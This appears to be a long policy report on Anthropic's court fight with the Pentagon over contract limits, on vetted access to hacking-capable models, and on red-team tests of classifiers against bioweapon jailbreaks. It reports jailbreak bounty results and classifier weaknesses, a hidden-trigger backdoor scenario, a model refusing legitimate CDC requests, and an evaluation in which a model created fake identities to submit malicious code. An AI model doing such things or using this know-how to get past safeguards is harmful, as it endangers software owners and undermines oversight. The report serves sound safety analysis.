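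On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic's conduct didn't fit the definition of a supply chain risk, which she read as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking hard questions or negotiating stubbornly. Otherwise, the Secretary could apply the label to anyone he found too arrogant to trust, and the limits Congress had set on his power would have no effect.

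The facts also favored Anthropic. The company submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed model does not change, and to replace it Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department tests before approving. By the summer the department had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that a future model might contain a hidden modification. Lawfare's coverage of the July hearing describes this as a concern about undisclosed guardrails that would enforce the company's private morality. Lin replied that many software vendors could slip something into an update. The department had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining objection was that it distrusted the company.

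Lin also found that:

- the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment
- it had given the company no notice or chance to respond before acting, in violation of the Fifth
- Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would do, but nothing in the record showed that the department had considered any

She thought the government's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, Michael had kept negotiating, and officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities.

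The ruling is convincing on sabotage, because the department produced no evidence of it. It deals less fully with a supplier whose open, honest terms make its product unsuitable for the job. Lin answered that the department had always been free to buy from someone else. The department objected that this would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply. Lin pointed to the ordinary rules on excluded subcontractors. But the rule she quoted applies to companies the government has suspended, debarred or otherwise excluded, and it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, so it might not have covered Claude inside a contractor's software.

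The order didn't require the department to use Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The September ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the second designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, because the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 allows such challenges only there. The relevant section, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is similar to the older law, with some important differences.

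| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what end | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
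| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the department, 2–1, September 25 |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes its key passages. CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court and dislikes the ruling. Anthropic had argued that Congress wrote the law against hostile states and other bad actors. The majority found that the statute's verbs don't require bad motive or secrecy, so the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It took "manipulate" to mean to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow".

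The wording gives this reading some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the four verbs, which would be odd if all of them already required malice. It also wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

The majority had three factual reasons for thinking that Claude's restrictions could threaten operations:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it wants to prevent.
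- More than once, those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
- A dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas, which left the department unsure "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

The first is true of the training layer, but the limits that Anthropic refused to drop were in the usage policy. The majority's argument is therefore stronger against Claude's training than against the contract terms, even though the department acted because of the terms.

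Judge Lin writes that in 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. The episode shows that a restriction designed for the public can block legitimate government work, and that an agency may discover this only when it happens. It doesn't show that Claude Gov, the model the military used, would refuse in the same way.

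The two courts described the third very differently, though they probably had the same episode in mind. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive raised questions with a software vendor about the use of Claude. Nobody identified any step the company took to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The majority considered the same kind of event from the position of a commander, who has reason to doubt a tool after hearing that its supplier may object, even if the supplier later says it has no objection.

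The majority judges had signalled their thinking at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Katsas saying that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today", so it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the next one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who made up the majority with him, calling the technology "a fundamental black box". Katsas's remark identifies a real gap in Anthropic's defence, because the company's evidence that it cannot alter a deployed model does not cover what it might train into the next one. Lin answered a similar argument by saying that the department decides when to deploy the next model and can test it first.

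The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the department had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion, which the 2018 law allows in urgent cases. On speech, it held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI. This conflicts with Lin's finding of retaliation, though she was also reviewing the president's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, which went much further than excluding Claude from the department's supply chain.

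### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the panel, read the 2018 law differently from the majority. According to CCIA, she applied the same rules of interpretation, along with the law's history in Congress, and concluded that it covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". One such rule is that a general term at the end of a list covers things of the same kind as the items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, none of which much resembles an openly negotiated licence term.

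She also argued that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product. At the hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

Her phrase "willing and able to enforce" matters because the record on Claude Gov shows that Anthropic was willing to insist on its two limits but had no technical means of enforcing them. It could refuse to supply the next model or sue for breach of contract, as most suppliers can.

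### Testing the two readings

Four invented cases show how far apart the readings are.

| Supplier's conduct | If the law requires subversion | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly trains a model to do bad work on missions it dislikes | Covered | Covered |
| Openly sells a model that refuses to help make nerve agents | Not covered | Covered, if the department objects |
| Forbids a use by contract and can cut off supply after a breach | Not covered | Covered, if the department objects |
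| Locks an account after five wrong passwords | Not covered | Arguably covered by the words alone |

Both readings cover a hidden restriction, even if the supplier meant well, but they differ over restrictions that the supplier declares. No department would exclude a company over the password lock. It is in the table because it also "declines to grant or allow" use of the system, which suggests that the majority's definition excludes very little by itself. Nearly all the limits on the Secretary's power must then come from the 2018 law's requirement that he find exclusion necessary to protect national security and less intrusive measures not reasonably available. Courts tend to defer to the military on both findings. CCIA argues that the ruling could turn a protection against espionage into a way to coerce suppliers in contract talks.

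The narrower reading leaves out some real risks. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* repeats an argument that the think tank made to the appeals court in support of the government. It says a vendor that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. This is correct, since soldiers whose software stops working are in the same danger whatever the vendor's motive. But that doesn't necessarily mean Congress included every such risk in this law, since an agency can usually deal with an open restriction by not buying the product.

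### When a limit makes a tool unreliable

A limit that protects outsiders becomes a reliability problem for the operator when it can affect a task already under way and the operator couldn't have planned for it. Similarly, a truck with a limiter set at 90 km/h is reliable for a driver who knows about the limiter, but it becomes unreliable if the limiter cuts in at unpredictable speeds or the driver learns about it halfway through overtaking.

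If a ban on autonomous strikes is clear and published, planners can mostly work around it by using another system for those strikes. The ban on mass surveillance is harder to plan around because "mass" has no obvious threshold. An analyst might begin with ten people's phone records and end with ten thousand without knowing when the ban began to apply. The wording of the weapons limit also varied. The usage policy prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", while Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) described the exception as "fully autonomous weapons". The two phrases may mean the same thing, but a military lawyer would want to know whether they do.

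Exceptions can also reduce reliability. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. This offer would have loosened a limit, but it would have been harder to plan around than a flat prohibition because an urgent mission would have depended on someone at Anthropic answering the call.

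The best evidence on whether Claude's restrictions endanger operations would be its refusal rate on the department's own tasks. Suppose testers put *N* realistic requests to Claude Gov and it refuses none of them. If each request has an independent chance *p* of a refusal, the chance of seeing no refusals at all is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ

Setting this to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*. After 3,000 clean tests, the department could be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. An operation that sends 10,000 similar requests might still meet about ten refusals. Ten refusals are a nuisance when staff are summarising reports, but could be fatal in a system that warns of incoming missiles.

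The requests in such a test have to resemble those of a real operation, including the disturbing ones. Even then, the test cannot rule out a hidden trigger. For example, a model might behave normally until a request contains the name of a particular country. To look for triggers, the department would need to inspect the model and its training, test for them specifically, and ask Anthropic for a full list of the behaviours it trained into the model. Michael mentioned an audit for malicious or unintended intrusions in the Anthropic technology already in use, but the department did not claim that it had found any wrongdoing.

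The test should also include whichever model would replace Claude. Every large language model refuses some requests and gets others wrong. If a rival refuses as often, excluding Claude does not make operations safer. The department could also measure how quickly it can switch to another model when one fails, because a refusal matters much less when a second system is ready. I found no sign in either court's account that the department ran such a comparison, and its concession about "black box" models makes me doubt that one would have singled out Claude.

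Determining whether the limits protect anyone would take different evidence. An inspector would need to know whether officials had considered using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous strikes, and whether the contract had stopped them. The department holds the records of those decisions. Claude Gov's monitor keeps risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, but they might help an inspector general who had access to them.

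### OpenAI's agreement and its "safety layer"

OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei attacked the deal in an internal memo that leaked to the press, and Judge Lin quotes parts of the memo. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater". He also called much of what they had said about these issues "straight up lies". Anthropic later published his apology for the memo's tone, in which he wrote that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was out of date.

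The memo is weak evidence about OpenAI's layer because it came from an angry competitor who partly took it back. But the dispute is about something that can be checked. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. If OpenAI's agreement contains that language, a layer that blocks only illegal requests would help enforce limits the law already sets, which could be valuable. A layer that also blocked lawful requests would restrict more, but the department could argue that it broke the contract.

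To find out which kind it is, testers could send the layer lawful requests that Anthropic's two limits would forbid and record which ones it blocks. They would also need to know whether the layer can intervene or only keeps records, as Claude Gov's monitor does, and whether the department can turn it off, because a model's refusals in a demonstration would prove little if an administrator could later remove them.

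Software that blocks a military user's request fits the definitions of "manipulate" and "deny" in the September ruling's majority opinion more closely than a contract term that nobody can enforce. OpenAI would be safe from designation only as long as the department was content with what the company's layer blocked. Some OpenAI and Google employees may have seen this danger, since a group of them, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

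### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider its ruling or, failing that, the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the circuit's own precedent, and the decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

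Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and Catholic theologians supported the petition, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat.

On November 20, before the full court had ruled, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could agree to rehear the case without reversing the ruling. The department's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law remains in force. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend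 it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the department obtains AI during a war. Their comparison did not include the people whom the two limits were meant to protect.

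## Restricted access to models with strong hacking abilities

Anthropic and OpenAI limit which customers can log in to their models that are best at breaking into software. Logins usually protect a system from intruders, but these also protect people who own vulnerable software.

Developers restrict access to these models because defenders and criminals often need the same help. A tester hired by a company and an extortionist may both ask a model to find a flaw in a server and write an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of the flaw. In its rules for Fable, the public version of its strongest model, Anthropic writes that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier that reads only the request cannot determine either, so a developer must block such work for everyone or find out who is asking, in which case the identity check also serves as a restriction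 on use.

### One model in two versions

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

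Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon to people who would not use them safely, so it wanted to give defenders a head start.

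In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with two-stage classifiers. According to SC Media, a probe first screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a separate classifier then decides what to do with anything the probe flags. Blocked requests went to an older, weaker model. In November Anthropic followed with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2.

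An attacker can therefore get the same abilities by jailbreaking Fable or by getting into a Mythos account. As with jailbreaks and theft of the weights, strengthening the control on one route does little good once the other route is easier.

### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access in tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three since October, when Glasswing's members moved to the highest. OpenAI calls its trusted-access programme Daybreak and has two. ("Red team" in this setting means people who attack an organisation's computers with its permission, rather than people who test an AI model's safeguards.)

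| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
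| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work, but not on the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Models trained for hacking, and fewer refusals on general models, including Astra |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic for access show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their work. For Red Team Access, they must also attest that they run background checks and use company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins.

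Red Team applicants must also show a track record. A testing firm can cite a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government.

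Some of this evidence is about the applicant's security rather than how it will use the model. An in-house team can support its application with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which shows that a company manages its information security. Such a company is probably less likely to have its login stolen, but the certificate doesn't show that its testers attack only what they have permission to attack. The confirmation about advance approval addresses that directly, though it is only the applicant's word.

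OpenAI's programme for individuals puts more weight on the login. Users need a physical security key, and a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager isn't enough. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that users go through a government ID check and the kind of customer checks that banks use. A physical key makes an account harder to steal, and also harder to lend or rent out, because the key can be in only one place at a time.

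What approval unlocks differs greatly between OpenAI's tiers. For OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits together:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with standard safeguards: 1.5%
- the same model with Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
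- GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red: 95.0%

Blue removed the filters around the model, but the model's training still made it refuse nearly everything in this test. An impostor who got into Blue would have gained little on these tasks. In Red, the model refuses so rarely that preventing misuse depends almost entirely on vetting and monitoring, so its refusal rate is the wrong evidence of how well misuse is prevented.

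Both companies monitor what approved customers do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a default retention period of 30 days for prompts and answers, which lets staff review what automated monitors flag. Some organisations are exempt from retention. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of flags, and only exempt organisations can join the programme there. Anthropic is therefore least able to investigate the past conversations of approved users on Bedrock.

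Either company can withdraw access at its own discretion. Anthropic can do so if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI whenever it thinks its service or business requires it. A banned user can no longer run the model, because it stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI also removes individuals who switch off the required account security. It has removed some people through no fault of their own, after finding an error in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. It did not say how many accounts were affected or explain what had gone wrong.

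### What one login protects

The first three of this report's four questions have several answers here, because the same login serves the company, its customers and outsiders.

| What or whom it protects | Against whom | Who bears the loss if it fails | The design if nothing else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's model and revenue | Resellers, and rivals who copy the model through its answers | The company | Admit anyone who pays, ban resale, limit volume, and never ask what the work is for |
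| Customers' code and prompts | Thieves with a stolen login, and the company's own staff | The customer, and anyone who runs software whose unpatched flaws appear in the prompts | Require strong logins, delete every conversation at once, and allow no human review |
| Owners of vulnerable software | Impostors, and approved users who attack without permission | The owners, and people who depend on their systems | Check every user and every target, keep records, and let reviewers read them |

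The actual programmes are a compromise, most obviously on data retention. Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so revenue doesn't seem to be its main reason for vetting.

The actual design differs most from one built only for software owners in how it checks targets. Both companies allow work only on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test, but they mostly rely on the customer to obey. A stricter service could refuse to attack a live server until its owner had placed an agreed code on it. That would slow down emergency work, and it would not stop someone from studying a copy of the software on their own machine and using the exploit elsewhere.

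The developer decides which organisations to admit, but the customer's administrators decide which people get access, and they can add users without a new application. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users in Defense Access, and on its Team plans approval applies to everyone in the organisation. Many users are therefore vetted only by their employer.

### Two failures that vetting didn't prevent

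Unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this, based on documents and a person familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, members of a private chat group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, and an employee of an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

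Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's. This concerns the security of Anthropic's systems, but the people most at risk were the owners of software with unpatched flaws. Their risk depended on what the group asked the model to do. Better evidence on that point is the report in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that the group used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity. That is reassuring if true, but it would mean that luck, rather than the access control, kept those owners safe.

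In the other case, the user was authorised to use the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Mythos 5 in July. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that during the evaluation the model created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Vetting users does not protect against a model that does harm on its own initiative, and the looser safeguards for approved users may make such harm easier. OpenAI recognises the same danger and advises Daybreak customers to run security work in closed environments and to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the model takes them.

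### What would show that vetting reduces attacks

Approval and refusal rates would be a start, but they are easy to misread because a fairly good check and a random lottery can have the same rates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are criminals. A fairly good check refuses 90 of the criminals and, by mistake, 5% of the 9,900 honest applicants, which is 495 people. It refuses 585 applicants in total, or 5.85%, and lets in 10 criminals. A lottery that refused 5.85% of applicants at random would let in about 94.

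Someone has to test the vetting to find out whether it screens out unsuitable applicants or admits people by chance. AI companies could red-team the vetting by hiring people to apply with forged papers, invented firms or borrowed identities, and counting how many get through. OpenAI announced that it gave US and British government testers an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to examine the model's abilities and safeguards, but that access doesn't by itself test who else can get an account.

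The amount of misuse found among approved users would be more direct evidence, provided that the company also reports how reliably it detects misuse. A count of zero could mean that there was no misuse or that the monitors missed it. Planting realistic violations and counting how many the monitors catch would help distinguish these cases. Attack totals for the whole internet are less useful, because a rise in AI-assisted attacks could come from open models or from access that criminals bought from illicit resellers.

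Vetting users can matter only until comparable open models appear. As an illustration, if defenders fixed 10% of the remaining flaws each month, about 53% (0.9⁶) would remain unfixed after six months and about 28% after twelve. A head start is therefore worth much less if patching is slow. Patching seems to be the constraint, since Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and fixing the many flaws its models find.

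| Evidence | What the companies' programme documents give |
|---|---|
| Approval and refusal rates | Nothing. Anthropic gives target review times of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access |
| Misuse among approved users | Nothing. OpenAI says it doesn't expect its checks to stop all misuse |
| Time until comparable open models | No estimate in months. Anthropic said in April that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread |
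| What approval unlocks | OpenAI's completion rates for one set of advanced requests |

The companies have described their requirements for access in detail but have published almost nothing about whether those requirements work. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the signs that reveal false applicants would help others avoid detection. Publishing yearly totals of applications, refusals and bans would carry little of that risk.

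### Who is left out, and who decides

Restricted access favours large organisations. Independent researchers can't apply for either company's red-team tier, even if their work requires writing exploits, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Access has also depended on nationality. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that on June 12 the White House ordered that no foreign national use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending both for everyone. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

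Anthropic has responded by widening access. In June it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* then announced that business customers could run Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, and offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Claude Security works well for defenders who mainly need to find and fix their own flaws, because they can do so without directing the model freely. It is less help to a freelance tester who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable before a client will pay to fix it.

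The privacy objection is stronger for security work than for most uses of a chatbot. A security team's prompts may describe unpatched holes in its employer's network, so a 30-day store of them would be valuable to a thief. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* relays Anthropic's assurances that it doesn't train models on the retained data, logs all human access to it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. These measures limit what Anthropic does with the data, but someone could still steal it. Letting customers keep the records on their own infrastructure, as Anthropic plans to do with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would remove the central store, but Anthropic's monitoring would then depend on records held by the customers it monitors.

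Restricting access also gives the AI companies power over other firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models is becoming a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data, so a firm that is refused access can lose business. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn or explain a failed identity check. Its contract also makes most customers cover what OpenAI has to pay to a "third party" if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. The clause protects OpenAI from third-party claims, including those from the owner of a hacked system, but it doesn't give the owner a right to payment.

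When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it conceded part of this objection and suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be better suited to run such work. By October it was instead sharing the decisions on its highest tier with the US government. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an outside policy analysis, urges policymakers to treat these abilities as a national security risk. Officials may well know things about an applicant that a company can't find out, but the June order showed that a government can also cut off defenders in allied countries overnight. Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic also decides the new application.

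## Tests of the safeguards against biological weapons misuse

Vetting each customer is practical when a limited number of organisations want a model for hacking. Anthropic can't vet everyone who asks Claude about biology, so it relies mainly on classifiers. It introduced them with Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, as part of its ASL-3 standard. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but couldn't rule it out.

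At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the threat comes mainly from people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who would need a model's help repeatedly over a long project. The company therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which could give such a person reliable help at every step. It doesn't try to keep single, widely available facts from users.

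### From written rules to a filter

Training starts with a *constitution*, a list of rules in plain English about what to block and allow. (Anthropic also uses this word for the principles it trains Claude on.) For ASL-3, the company sorted uses of its models into three groups: prohibited, possibly legitimate but relevant to weapons, and clearly harmless. A language model then writes sample requests and answers for each group, and engineers train a separate model on the samples until it can tell harmful exchanges from permitted ones. When the rules change, the engineers can generate new samples and train again.

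*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, which has two classifiers. One checks the request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and, after each word or part of a word, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless questions, so a figure for resistance to attack means little without the share of ordinary requests that the classifier blocks.

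Anthropic also uses more powerful classifiers to examine conversations afterwards, which is too late to stop an answer but can reveal a jailbreak that the first filters missed. The company pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys. It can exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking, and can withdraw an exemption if it suspects misuse.

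Action against accounts makes it riskier to search for a jailbreak by trial and error. A paid tester can keep trying after a thousand blocked requests, but each blocked request from a real attacker would give the monitors another chance to notice them. The attacker might open a new account, though, and Anthropic's May 2025 reports contain no figure for how often the monitors catch a jailbreak in use.

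Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of how fast the company can repair a filter. Researchers divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming into an older and a newer half. They had a language model write variations on the older ones and trained a classifier on the result. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though putting it into service could take days. The repair also raised the rate of wrongful blocks on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

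### The 2025 tests

For the January 2025 study, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. None of the 113 reports covered all ten questions. One seemed to at first, but the researchers found that a software error had let some text through after the classifier flagged it.

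The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more permissive version and tested it automatically.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the rules | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Who or what attacked it | People, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% range: 3,242 to 7,417) | Software that combined known and new jailbreaks |
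| Result | Nobody answered all ten questions | Success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% |
| Harmless use | About 44% of traffic refused | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | Higher than the later version's | 23.7% |

People had therefore attacked the version that Anthropic couldn't sell, and only software had attacked the one it could.

The 86% starting rate in the automated test also depends partly on how the researchers chose the prompts. When they replayed a sample of the human testers' prompts, a model with refusal training but no classifiers gave harmful answers only 14% of the time, and adding both classifiers cut that to 0.5%. The starting rates differ largely because many human testers had altered their questions so much that even a model with no safeguards rarely gave an answer that counted as harmful. For the automated test, the researchers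 removed prompts that failed against an unguarded model.

Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Anthropic notes that the jailbroken answers usually had less detail than an unguarded model's. Their total score was about 69% of that model's. But testers moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they had little reason to improve it, and on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

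Neither exercise tested the classifiers that Anthropic launched in May, which were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust as a result. Its automated tests of the release candidate were encouraging:

- It blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions.
- It blocked 98.3% of successful attacks saved from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system.
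- It blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions in two published biology tests.

The last two figures are not bad results, because the most dangerous questions were deliberately left out of those tests. A higher score might only mean that the classifier blocks more ordinary science. However, the people who attacked classifiers close to the launch version found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had remedies for them.

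### The 2026 successor

By January 2026 Anthropic had a design that needed much less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three others. Like Fable 5's later classifiers, it starts with a probe of the model's internal activity, which passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier that evaluates the request and the answer together. The probe doesn't block anything by itself, so engineers can set it to flag freely without annoying users.

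In the table, a serious failure is an attack that produced answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
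| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found only one serious failure, after 30 hours, and nobody got the system to answer all eight questions.

The saving in cost is beyond doubt. The gain in robustness is less certain, because it rests on a single failure. If the final system were no better than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 serious failures. If failures are rare and independent, the chance of seeing one or none is then

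e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

The new system is probably more robust, but luck could explain the difference. The data can't show any improvement over the two intermediate designs.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody in the programme had found one, so a bounty that turns up no universal jailbreaks doesn't show that a stronger team would fail.

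The models behind the filters have meanwhile become more dangerous. In its June 2026 *system card* (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. The 2025 classifiers had to stop people with basic training, but Fable's may have to stop people with far more skill and money, for whom 30 hours of work is a smaller obstacle.

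In September's card for the next version, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. The passage is mainly about hacking, so it provides little evidence of how well the biology classifiers resist jailbreaks.

### Hours of expert effort

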